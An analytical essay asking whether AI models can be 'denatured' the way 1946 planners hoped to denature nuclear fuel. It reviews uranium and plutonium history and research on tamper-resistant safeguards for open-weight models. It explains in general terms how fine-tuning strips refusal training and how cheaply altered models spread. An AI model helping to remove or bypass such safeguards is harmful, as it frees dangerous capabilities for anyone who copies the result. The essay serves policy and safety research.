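# Does AI have an analogue to denaturing? Whether technical safeguards can make widely shared AI capability harmless

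## What was denaturing meant to do, and what is being compared with it?

Nuclear denaturing means adding an isotope of the same element to uranium or plutonium so that the material still fuels a reactor but does not readily make a bomb. Isotopes are forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight but behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemical processing cannot remove the added isotope. The idea became public in March 1946, as part of an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. It was attractive because nations with no reason to trust each other could share a dangerous technology if the material they held was of little use for weapons.

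Developers and governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Capable AI models are useful to almost everyone, but some could also help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. Could a developer alter such a model so that it is safe for anyone to have?

### The report of March 1946

The American proposal is usually named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that Secretary of State James Byrnes set up in January 1946 to prepare a position for the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Its other members were Vannevar Bush, James Conant, John McCloy and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb. The committee wanted the technical facts first, so it appointed a board of five consultants led by Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee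 Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The other consultants were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and three company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

The consultants worked on the problem for more than seven weeks, toured the installations at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and finished on March 16. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, presents their plan as "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build".

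They had first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, but dropped it because they did not believe that inspection alone could enforce a ban among rival nations that each ran their own mines and reactors. They instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body under the United Nations that would do the dangerous work itself. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate the large plants that produce fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction used in reactors and bombs. It would also have sole charge of research on atomic explosives. Nations and firms could do most other atomic work under licence.

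The consultants valued this arrangement highly because nobody would have to prove a motive to establish a violation. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anybody else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner says the ore is for. The consultants also wanted the Authority's plants and stockpiles spread across countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no lead over the rest.

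None of the plan was carried out. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology* how the financier Bernard Baruch, as American representative, took a harder version of it to the United Nations in June 1946. By then Washington had largely lost whatever hope it had of an agreement. In the December vote, ten members were in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. So nobody ever tried denaturing in the setting the consultants intended, with the material under international ownership.

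### What denaturing would have opened to nations

A complete international monopoly would have been simpler to draw up, but the consultants expected its restrictions to cause resentment, create some of the same suspicion and deceit as inspection, and eventually erode support for the plan. They wanted to leave as much as possible in national and private hands, so they needed a line between the activities that required international control and those that did not.

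An activity was dangerous, in their scheme, if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, either as it stood or after subtle alterations. The problems were getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 (the fissile isotope of uranium) in suitable quality and quantity, and turning these into weapons. Four kinds of work fell on that side of the line:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
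- enriching uranium in its fissile isotope;
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
- research and development on atomic explosives.

Safe activities were those "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", given minimal supervision and regardless of what the operators intended. Independence from intentions was important because pledges and licences depend on good behaviour, and the consultants were looking for work in which behaviour mattered as little as possible.

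Radioactive tracers, which researchers use to follow a substance through a body or an industrial process, were easily classed as safe. Reactors were harder to classify because they need fissile material, and a government with enough undiluted fissile material has the main ingredient of a bomb. Denaturing was meant to allow some reactors to be classed as safe too.

Barnard and colleagues claimed that no method then known could make an effective explosive from denatured material without first removing the denaturant. They doubted that a better weapon design could use the material as it was, and said that developing one would in any case take a very major scientific and technical effort. The material would lose nothing essential to its use as reactor fuel. A nation could remove the denaturant, but it would need engineers of considerable skill and complex installations, which would be smaller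 than the wartime plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford but still a large undertaking. Twelve Manhattan Project scientists repeated this point in a State Department press release of April 1946 and warned against relying on denaturing alone.

The consultants did not rely on denaturing alone. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they proposed that an installation be considered safe if its material was both denatured and too little for a bomb, provided that the installation did not itself make large quantities of suitable material. If it met only one of the first two conditions, it might still be considered safe with some supervision. An installation with large amounts of material that was not denatured, or not necessarily denatured, would be considered dangerous.

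Small research reactors met both conditions. They would run at too low a power to produce militarily significant amounts of any material, and the consultants thought a country could have a dozen or more of them without real danger. Scientists would get strong sources of neutrons and gamma rays, and hospitals and laboratories would get radioactive materials too short-lived to ship from a distant plant. The Authority would approve the designs, lease out the denatured fuel and send its own researchers to visit from time to time, partly as colleagues and partly as inspectors.

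The consultants admitted that power reactors were less clearly safe. Each would produce 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts and hold enough material for a small number of weapons. The case for their safety rested on both denaturing and supervision. The reactors must contain no extra uranium or thorium, since either would absorb neutrons and turn into new fissile material. The consultants suggested iron or lead for the internal structure, fixed so that nobody could replace it, and they wanted the Authority's engineers to visit often.

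A government that diverted the fuel anyway would have to shut the reactor down, clean the intensely radioactive fission products out of the fuel, separate the fissile material from its denaturant, and build plants for making weapons. The consultants estimated that this would take "some two or three years" for the material from one reactor. This estimate is their clearest statement of what they expected denaturing to achieve, which was a delay. The delay was useful because the steps were "spectacular", so other governments would see them and have time to respond.

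The fuel for safe reactors could come only from dangerous plants, which generate power as they produce it. The consultants worked out that dangerous plants would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from safe reactors, so roughly half of all atomic power would stay an international monopoly, however well denaturing worked. Their reason was that no atomic energy programme as a whole could rule out bomb material without depending on the motives of the people who ran it. But once an international body had charge of the dangerous plants, it could supply others with fuel whose safety did not depend on the recipients' motives.

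They also wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that an agency unable to keep redrawing it would not deserve confidence. They did not rule out in principle that a new discovery could make denatured material usable in weapons. This is one reason they gave the Authority its own research laboratories, including one for explosives. They left open how the Authority could, in practice, take a safe activity back from nations after new knowledge had shown it to be dangerous.

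International ownership of the mines and production plants was to provide most of the security, and denaturing determined how much of the field could lie outside the Authority's monopoly. Time magazine overstated its importance by calling the passage on denaturing the report's "heart & soul" and claiming that the whole plan depended on it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that denaturing could have filled even this limited role, and think people in 1946 wrongly believed it was technically possible.

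### How an AI model comes to exist, and how people share it

The systems at issue are large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to compute a likely continuation of any text. The weights start out random. In training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, compares each guess at the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights encode grammar, arithmetic, programming and a good deal of chemistry and biology. Knowledge of poisons isn't stored in a separate set of weights that the developer could delete, because the same weights serve many subjects.

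*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international AI institutions, argues that making a frontier model takes hugely expensive equipment and energy, even though the finished model is intangible. This is its answer to the common objection that AI is mere "intangible" software. The finished weights are a file, which costs next to nothing to copy.

Developers rarely release a model straight after this first training. They first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can turn a raw text-predictor into a helpful assistant, or adapt a general model to legal work or to a language that the original data covered poorly. Developers also use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They supply examples of refusals to requests for, say, a nerve-agent recipe,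 and the model then tends to refuse similar requests.

AI safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, and the most familiar is refusal training. It changes how the model responds but may leave most of what it has learned in place. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits the help it could give, from its guardrails and disposition, which determine how much of that help a user gets.

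A safeguard's value depends heavily on how the developer shares the model. The developer can run the model on servers that it or a cloud company controls, so that users send in text and get back only the answer. Or it can publish the weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, defines an open-weight model as one whose trained weights third parties can download, run and adapt, and stresses that they can do so without continuing to depend on a central provider. Free tools now let people run compressed versions of such models on consumer hardware. Gomes reports that by 2025 the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them altered versions of other people's models.

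A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can layer several safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, describes developers combining measures in training, deployment and later monitoring so that a single failure does less damage. A second program can screen requests and check answers, and the company can close the account of a customer who keeps asking about pathogens. Publishing the weights removes most of these safeguards, since the downloader decides what software runs around the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass such add-on filters.

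The remaining safeguards are inside the model, and anyone who downloads it has the same tools as the developer to change them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors can fine-tune an open-weight model for harmful purposes, remove code meant to prevent misuse, or undo earlier safety training. Changing a model's weights or internal workings to undo its safeguards is called tampering. Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to do it, according to the same report, and the worry is about the few who are highly motivated. Once they have downloaded the model, the developer cannot take it back.

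### Why anyone would want a denatured model

Developers could avoid the risks of open weights by keeping every capable model on a server, but doing so would give up the benefits of sharing weights. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, found in 2024 that widely available weights bring more people into AI development, take some market control away from a few large companies, and let people use models without sharing their data with a third party. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that open weights help safety research. It also puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so the question concerns models close to the frontier.

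For many countries, the alternative to open weights is dependence on other countries. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI runs on; the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China roughly 15 per cent. A government without its own processors can download a model trained elsewhere or send its data abroad. The consultants of 1946 faced a comparable problem with nations that wanted reactors and could not be expected to leave the whole field to others for ever.

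An AI equivalent of denaturing would be a lasting change that leaves a model useful but not dangerous, even in the hands of somebody who wants to misuse it. "Lasting" here means hard to reverse rather than irreversible, since the original denaturing was reversible too. Its strength depends on how much equipment, skill and time an actor would need to restore a capability that the developer removed or blocked. For denatured reactor fuel, the consultants said this would take a separation plant, skilled engineers and two or three years. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes a similar goal for AI, safeguards whose removal would take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

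The comparison is loose in places. Training a frontier model resembles the work of the dangerous plants, and the weights resemble the material they produced. But the Authority was to lease its fuel while keeping title to it, and it could have counted what it leased. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a complete copy and can make any number of others, so the half of the 1946 rule that concerned quantity has no obvious counterpart. AI also has no equivalent of the Authority. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies do most of the work on AI, the knowledge is widely held, and the barriers to entry are lower. Even if a model were perfectly denatured, the company that made it could also train one that wasn't.

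Several methods might still do some of what denaturing was meant to do. In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model further so that it no longer shows specified knowledge. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before the model learns from it. Some researchers work directly on tamper resistance, the amount of effort (in training steps, data, money or time) that a safeguard withstands before it fails. In a capability-limited release, a developer shares only models that it judges too weak to be dangerous.

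Under structured access, people use the model through its keeper's servers, under rules, and never receive the weights. This is custody, because the safety comes from who holds the model and the model itself is unchanged. For decades, publishers of films, games and software have tried something between denaturing and custody. They give every customer the product with a lock inside it, and hope that the lock holds on a machine the customer controls.

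## How well did denaturing work?

The State Department published the consultants' report on March 28, 1946, and readers soon wanted to know how denaturing worked and how much protection it gave. The government could say little because the technical facts were secret. *Time* remarked that only a handful of insiders knew the method, though scientists all over the world could guess at it. Oppenheimer himself explained it to congressmen, but according to the historian Gregg Herken's *Notes for Chapter Nine* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, the explanation baffled them, and they regretted that there was no simpler way to keep the peace.

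### The statement of April 9, 1946

General Groves called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to clear up the question as far as secrecy allowed. Twelve of them signed a short statement, which the State Department (1946) released on April 9. Few people knew the subject better. Among the signers, Glenn Seaborg had helped discover plutonium, Hans Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, and Manson Benedict had run a division of the company that designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium isotopes. Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who also signed, had been among the five consultants, so they were partly correcting how the public had read them.

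The twelve first explained that denaturing is possible because a material's value in a bomb depends partly on properties that matter less in a reactor. An additive can therefore spoil the material for bombs while preserving much of its peaceful use. Since the additive is an isotope, a government that wanted to remove it would need a plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

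The scientists estimated that building such a plant and running it long enough to supply a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. The consultants' estimate of two or three years also covered cleaning the fuel and building the weapons plants, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the scientists now allowed for a delay as short as one year.

The scientists also attached a condition that matters more than the figures. Most of the delay would come from building the plant, so a government that already had one ready to run would need only some months before it could produce bombs in significant numbers. Without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, the scientists wrote, it would be "unwise to rely on denaturing" for a delay of even a year. The protection therefore depended on whether the holder of the fuel had a plant, and someone would have to search for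 plants to find out, because examining the fuel would not reveal them.

The twelve scientists also said that a denaturant's effect varied from one material to another, and that in some cases it would leave a bomb possible but much less effective. Denaturing would also affect peaceful uses to different degrees, so nobody could judge the method's value precisely without more experience of reactors and their costs. The scientists still thought denaturing would most probably help the consultants' plan, but said it could not provide adequate safety by itself.

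Baruch took the same view in June, when he presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the United Nations. He said that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure, and that denatured material would need its own controls. In *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Herken calls denaturing perhaps the weakest element of the plan and adds that Oppenheimer later acknowledged this.

The United Nations talks stopped in November 1949, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. By then the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb. Governments then built reactors under national control, and the evidence on denaturing comes from the fuels those reactors used and produced.

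### Uranium and the 20 per cent line

Uranium was the easier element to denature because its ore already contains the denaturant. The metal in the ore is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by sorting atoms whose weights differ by little more than 1 per cent, which takes many stages. Mixing uranium-238 back in is much easier. The US National Nuclear Security Administration still does this with highly enriched uranium that the military no longer needs, and its *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes how industry receives the diluted product as reactor fuel.

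Dilution works well at the concentrations that most power stations use. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), writing in Science, put ordinary commercial fuel at 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, which is too weak to sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a thief or a government cannot simply turn it into a weapon. But the danger rises gradually with concentration. As the share of uranium-235 increases, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falls until it becomes practical.

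Regulators still need a definite number, and they settled on 20 per cent. Uranium below that line counts as low-enriched, while uranium at or above it counts as highly enriched and is generally recognised by governments as directly usable in weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) notice *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) defines high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, as uranium with between 10 and 20 per cent uranium-235.

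| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 0.7% | about 140 |
| Ordinary power-reactor fuel | 3–5% | about 32 to 19 |
| HALEU | 10% to just under 20% | 9 to just over 4 |
| Highly enriched uranium | 20% or more | 4 or fewer |

Further enrichment reverses the dilution, and the ratios in the table show roughly how much work is left. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already removed at least three-quarters of the uranium-238 that accompanied each atom of uranium-235 in the ore. Enrichment to 20 per cent removes about 97 per cent. A country that buys HALEU therefore gets fuel for which the supplier has done most of the separation, while a country that buys ordinary fuel would have considerably more left to do. Both would need an enrichment plant to finish.

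The 20 per cent limit was based partly on cost. Kemp and colleagues trace it to 1954, when the United States wanted to export research reactors under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied uranium at various enrichment levels for the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge. The Commission concluded that fuel enriched to less than 10 per cent was unusable in weapons in any amount, but that fuel between 10 and 20 per cent had "weapon significance" if a country had enough of it. It still allowed exports up to 20 per cent, partly because it worried that reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more, but required the quantities to stay below the significant amount.

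This was close to the consultants' rule of 1946, which required a safe installation's material to be both denatured and too little for a bomb. Regulators later dropped the part about quantity. After another study in the mid-1960s, the Commission exempted any amount of uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent from its domestic security rules, and in 1979 its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adopted the same threshold in its physical protection rule. J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 per cent could be used in weapons.

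Kemp and colleagues do not know why the regulators disregarded the earlier finding, because the details remain classified. They suggest that the risk looked small because only research reactors used much HALEU, each held little of it, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The industry representatives who advised the Commission also expected most future reactors to run on plutonium, a far better bomb material, which made HALEU seem a minor concern.

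### The dispute over HALEU

For decades the lack of a rule about quantity made little difference, because nobody used HALEU in bulk. New reactor designs have changed this. Some very small reactors lose so many neutrons that they need HALEU just to start, and according to Kemp and colleagues most designers prefer 19.75 per cent, since more uranium-235 makes almost every design problem easier. That is also the strength at which dilution protects least. The US government was funding more than ten reactor concepts with cores that hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

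Kemp and colleagues estimate that uranium enriched below about 12 per cent is impractical for weapons, and think that a single reactor might hold enough HALEU for a bomb. They recommend keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12 per cent enrichment. If industry insists on more highly enriched fuel, they want large quantities guarded as strictly as highly enriched uranium and plutonium, with security that prevents theft rather than only detecting it early. Without such limits, they say, countries with HALEU could be only days from a bomb, and other governments would get no warning.

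The American Nuclear Society (2024) rejected this in an open letter to Science. Research reactors worldwide have used HALEU for more than 60 years, it argued, with no evidence that anyone tried to divert it. The Society gave much of the credit to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear material. It also said that making an explosive from HALEU would be very complex, and impossible with some types of fuel. It called the phrase "only days away from a bomb" inflammatory. It wanted any change to the 20 per cent line to come from international agreement, not from the United States alone.

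The Society's evidence is weaker than it looks. Its sixty years of experience come from research reactors with small cores, where the quantity alone gave protection, so it is weak evidence about power reactors that hold tonnes of the fuel. The good record may also be due to inspection as much as to the fuel. Outsiders are poorly placed to judge whether anyone could build such a weapon. Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, replied for the US government that her agency had regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU and was about to commission a report from the National Academies, but that such reports are largely classified. She listed enrichment as one of several important factors, along with the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel.

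The quantity rule may return. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) examines how much HALEU should require the strictest protection. Meanwhile, *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the US government made a third round of conditional commitments to provide the fuel in July 2026, for a nuclear-powered NASA mission to Mars and for a small reactor that Radiant plans to supply to the US Air Force.

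### Plutonium

Plutonium has no counterpart to uranium-238, the plentiful isotope that keeps weakly enriched uranium from exploding. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make plutonium-239, the isotope weapons makers want, when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes, mainly plutonium-240 but also plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. The proposed denaturants were plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, which build up during a power station's normal operation. Diluting plutonium with another element would not help, because a chemist could separate them.

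The 1946 plan needed plutonium denaturing to work. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1*, lecture notes by Henry Sokolski of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, explains that the consultants thought uranium was very scarce. They expected a large power industry to run on plutonium made in other reactors, so much of the denatured fuel in national hands would have been plutonium.

The heavier isotopes make plutonium harder to use in a weapon, but not impossible, because they emit more heat and neutrons, which complicates design and handling. According to Sokolski, several of the scientists who advised the consultants already knew in 1946 that better weapon designs might overcome the problem, and American tests in the late 1940s proved those designs. The April statement's admission that denaturing would sometimes leave a weapon possible may refer to this.

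In 1962, the United States tested a nuclear explosive made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more of the heavier isotopes than weapons makers prefer. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* describes a successful underground explosion in Nevada with a yield of less than 20 kilotons. The plutonium came from Britain under a 1958 defence agreement. In July 1977, the government declassified the fact that such plutonium could make a nuclear explosive, and it released more information in 1994.

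Jones (2013) observes in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium* that the test should have settled the matter, but its details have caused some of the fiercest controversy. The Department of Energy defines weapon-grade plutonium as containing no more than 7 per cent plutonium-240, but it will not reveal the composition of the plutonium it tested because the figure might help somebody build a bomb. Sceptics can therefore question how closely that material resembled the plutonium a modern power station produces.

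That is a fair doubt about a single test, but the Department also based its official conclusion on its records of many other tests and on its ability to predict how weapons behave. In a 1997 passage that Kemp and colleagues quote, the Department went further and said that even a state or a smaller group with technology no better than that of the first nuclear weapons could make a reliable weapon from reactor-grade plutonium.

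Some nuclear engineers still regard the isotopes as a useful barrier. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels* argues that in high-temperature reactors that burn HALEU in coated particles, the fuel stays in the reactor so long that its plutonium becomes unattractive for direct use in weapons, and its remaining uranium unattractive as material for an enrichment plant. The paper adds that a thief would need to steal about 150,000 pebbles of fresh fuel, roughly a two-year supply for such a reactor, to have even a theoretical chance of making one weapon.

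The Department of Energy has explained why a country with nuclear weapons would avoid reactor-grade plutonium. It is much more radioactive than weapon-grade plutonium, so the factories would need expensive remote-handling equipment, and military crews might receive more radiation. American law also forbids the military to use plutonium from licensed civilian reactors. But reactor-grade plutonium is unattractive only to a government that has something better, as the United States does with its large stock of weapon-grade plutonium. A government whose only plutonium comes from power stations would be choosing between a poor weapon material and none.

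For plutonium, then, the delay the consultants hoped for largely disappears. They had counted the time needed to build a plant to remove the denaturant, but a weapons maker who can leave the denaturant in does not need that plant. Someone who starts with spent fuel still has to extract the plutonium, which is dangerous because the material is intensely radioactive, but the extraction can be done chemically.

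International rules make one exception based on plutonium's isotopes. Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, a government can ask for plutonium to be exempted from the ordinary controls if it is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that gives off enough heat to power spacecraft. However, the exempt material is used as a heat source, not as a general reactor fuel, and plutonium from a normal power station contains only a few per cent plutonium-238. Below the 80 per cent mark, the IAEA's material accounting ignores isotopes, so a kilogram of plutonium from a power station counts the same as a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium.

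### Why denatured uranium still needs inspectors

In his lecture slides *Early International Nuclear Controls*, Sokolski judges denaturing ineffective. This is fair for plutonium but too harsh for uranium. Low-enriched fuel remains a real obstacle for a country that cannot enrich it further, and Kemp and colleagues count only a handful of countries that control the necessary technology. Even the United States has no fully domestic enrichment capability, according to an August 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's auditing office, although its law and policy rule out foreign enrichment technology for national security needs.

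Geology contributed to this partial success. Uranium turned out to be more abundant than predicted and much cheaper to use than plutonium, so the power industry came to rely on low-enriched uranium. If the forecasts of the 1940s had been right, the usual fuel for the world's reactors might have been plutonium, for which denaturing gives little protection.

The delay from denaturing uranium depends on whether a country already has a separation plant. A country without one would have to build it first, which the scientists of 1946 thought would account for most of a one-to-three-year delay. A country with a working plant could start separating the same fuel at once and finish within months. The consultants' answer was to give the Authority a monopoly on separation plants.

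Governments never adopted that monopoly. Present rules let a country enrich uranium and extract plutonium from spent fuel, and rely on inspectors to notice if it misuses either. The consultants had rejected this arrangement. In Nuclear Policy 101, Sokolski takes a stricter test from their report, which specialists now call timely warning. Inspectors must be able to detect a diversion early enough for other governments to stop it before it produces a bomb. He argues that inspection cannot meet this test for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because a prepared country could turn them into a weapon within days or hours.

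Inspectors have a better chance with low-enriched uranium, because it must be enriched further before it can be used in a weapon, and they can watch known plants for signs of this. Secret plants are a harder problem. In 1946 an enrichment plant was too large to hide, but the gas centrifuges that have since replaced gaseous diffusion need far less space and electricity. Inspectors have to look for undeclared plants as well as count the fuel, because a hidden plant could cut the delay from years to months without any change in the fuel.

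## What would an AI model need in order to count as denatured?

How well denatured uranium protects depends on who holds it. AI safeguards vary in the same way, so a fair comparison needs more than one yardstick. These five tests come from what the consultants and scientists of 1946 hoped denaturing would do, and from where it fell short:

1. The dangerous capability is gone or blocked.
2. The useful capability remains.
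3. Restoring the dangerous capability is costly and slow compared with getting it another way.
4. Other people would notice the restoration.
5. Someone who does not trust the maker can check the result.

The first two restate the original definition, which Time quoted in 1946: denatured materials "do not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives" but still have peaceful uses. The next two reflect the consultants' hope for a delay of two or three years, during which other governments would see what was happening. The last follows from the plan's purpose, an agreement between rivals.

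Low-enriched uranium meets these conditions fairly well. It can fuel a reactor but will not explode, and a laboratory can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample without relying on the supplier's word. Enriching it to weapons grade is slow for a country that must first build a plant, and inspectors can detect the work if they can find the plant. Reactor-grade plutonium does not qualify, because a weapons maker can use it as it is.

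Nuclear engineers grade reactor designs in a similar way. The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) uses six measures of how well a system resists a government that wants a bomb. Four cover the technical difficulty, cost and duration of the government's attempt, and the type of fissile material it would yield. The other two are the probability of detecting the attempt and how efficiently inspectors use their resources to detect it. The method covers institutions as well as engineering because delaying a government is more useful if someone can detect the attempt in the meantime.

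### How much effort is enough?

Developers cannot expect to make it impossible to restore a model's harmful capabilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make this laborious. Someone therefore has to decide how much effort restoration must take for a model to count as denatured.

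*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) gave an early answer. A released model should be so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". The paper tests this by comparing the released model with one whose weights are random. When an attacker has few examples of the harmful task, it measures how much better the released model performs after both are fine-tuned on them. When examples are plentiful, it measures how much computing the attacker saves by starting from the released model. A perfect safeguard would reduce either advantage to zero.

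Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small language model and a set of professional biographies. The model was supposed to identify a person's profession but not their gender, and the researchers had replaced the pronouns to make gender harder to guess. During training they repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights to make it fail. They then attacked the finished model with 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings. The model learned to identify gender about as poorly as one with random weights, and it could still identify professions. The experiment shows that the standard is measurable, but guessing gender from a biography is very different from designing a pathogen, and the researchers left computing costs for later work.

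Starting from scratch is only one alternative to restoring the model. An attacker might also steal another model, pay an expert, or find what he needs in a library. If restoration costs R and the cheapest alternative costs A, the attacker will choose the cheaper of the two. Once R exceeds A, hardening the model further doesn't make the attacker's task any more expensive.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) defines a model's resistance in terms of the attacker's training budget. The defender first chooses the highest level of harmfulness it will accept. A model has strong resistance if it stays below that level however long the attacker trains it, and weak resistance if crossing the level takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. By this definition, the denaturing proposed in 1946 would have offered only weak resistance. The method assumes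 an attacker who cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so it does not cover the richest companies and governments.

Rosati and colleagues add three conditions. The model must keep its general abilities. The defence must also work against harmful examples the defender has never seen, since an attacker will not use the defender's set. Third, the model should still learn harmless tasks at about the normal speed, though they treat this condition as optional. Without it, they expect people with no bad intentions to push hard for the defence to be removed because it gets in the way of their work.

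Researchers have not settled on a mathematical definition. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, noted that it was still unclear exactly what makes a model "immunized" and proposed a definition based on the geometry of training. Fine-tuning is like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the model's error on the new task. Progress is slow in a long, narrow valley, where the ground curves sharply in one direction and hardly at all in another. The condition number is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest, so the aim is to make it large for harmful tasks. But *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) finds that a model can meet this condition and still be fine-tuned quickly for harmful tasks if the ground is steep where the released model starts. It recommends placing the model on a plateau as well.

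### What copying does to the cost

All these measures assume one attacker working alone. That is nearly sufficient for nuclear material, because separating one country's fuel does nothing to the fuel in another country. If N actors each restore their own supply at a cost of R, together they pay about N × R. With model weights, one actor pays R and the rest copy the result. If each copy costs c, which is close to zero, the total is about R + (N × c).

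Suppose, purely for illustration, that restoration costs $200,000 and 1,000 actors want it.

| | Material | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 1,000 × $200,000 = $200 million | $200,000, plus copying |
| Average per actor | $200,000 | about $200 |

For the weights to cost each actor as much on average as the material does, removing their safeguard would have to cost $200 million.

Even the $200 average overstates the protection the safeguard gives, because the first actor can pay the full $200,000 and the other 999 nothing. The safeguard therefore has to withstand the best-equipped actor who is willing to publish the result, whereas a barrier in a physical material only has to withstand each holder's own resources. A price of $200,000 would deter most lone criminals if each had to pay it, but it would not deter every company, government or wealthy enthusiast.

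In its account of open-weight risks, the NTIA describes an adversary who removes the safeguards by fine-tuning and then distributes the altered model freely. People already share such models. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. The person who publishes one need not intend any harm. Rosati and colleagues' concern about frustrated honest users is important because one of those users could do the difficult work of removing the safeguards for everyone else.

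The formulas exaggerate the contrast somewhat. An intelligence service that restored a model would probably keep it secret, so the next actor would have to spend R again. Nuclear restoration is also partly shareable, since a country with an enrichment plant could process fuel for its allies. But the plant would have to process every kilogram and somebody would have to carry the product across a border, whereas a restored model file can be copied and sent without either step.

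### When the protection ends

A safeguard in a released model provides protection until somebody removes it and shares the result, or another developer releases an equally capable model without it, whichever comes first. If a safeguard would take 18 months to defeat but a rival releases an unprotected equivalent after eight, it provides eight months of protection. It would still provide only eight months if it took twice as long to defeat.

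The developer has some influence over the first date and almost none over the second. Henderson and colleagues argued that restricted access requires every developer able to train a comparable model to agree on how to release it, because malicious actors can turn to whichever model is open. The second date may also be close, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. The consultants of 1946 avoided this problem in their plan, because the Authority's monopoly would have left no rival to offer undenatured fuel.

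The delays also start at different moments. The two or three years the consultants estimated would have begun when a government seized its fuel, and a second government that did the same ten years later would have faced much the same delay. A published model has a single delay for the whole world, which starts on the day of release.

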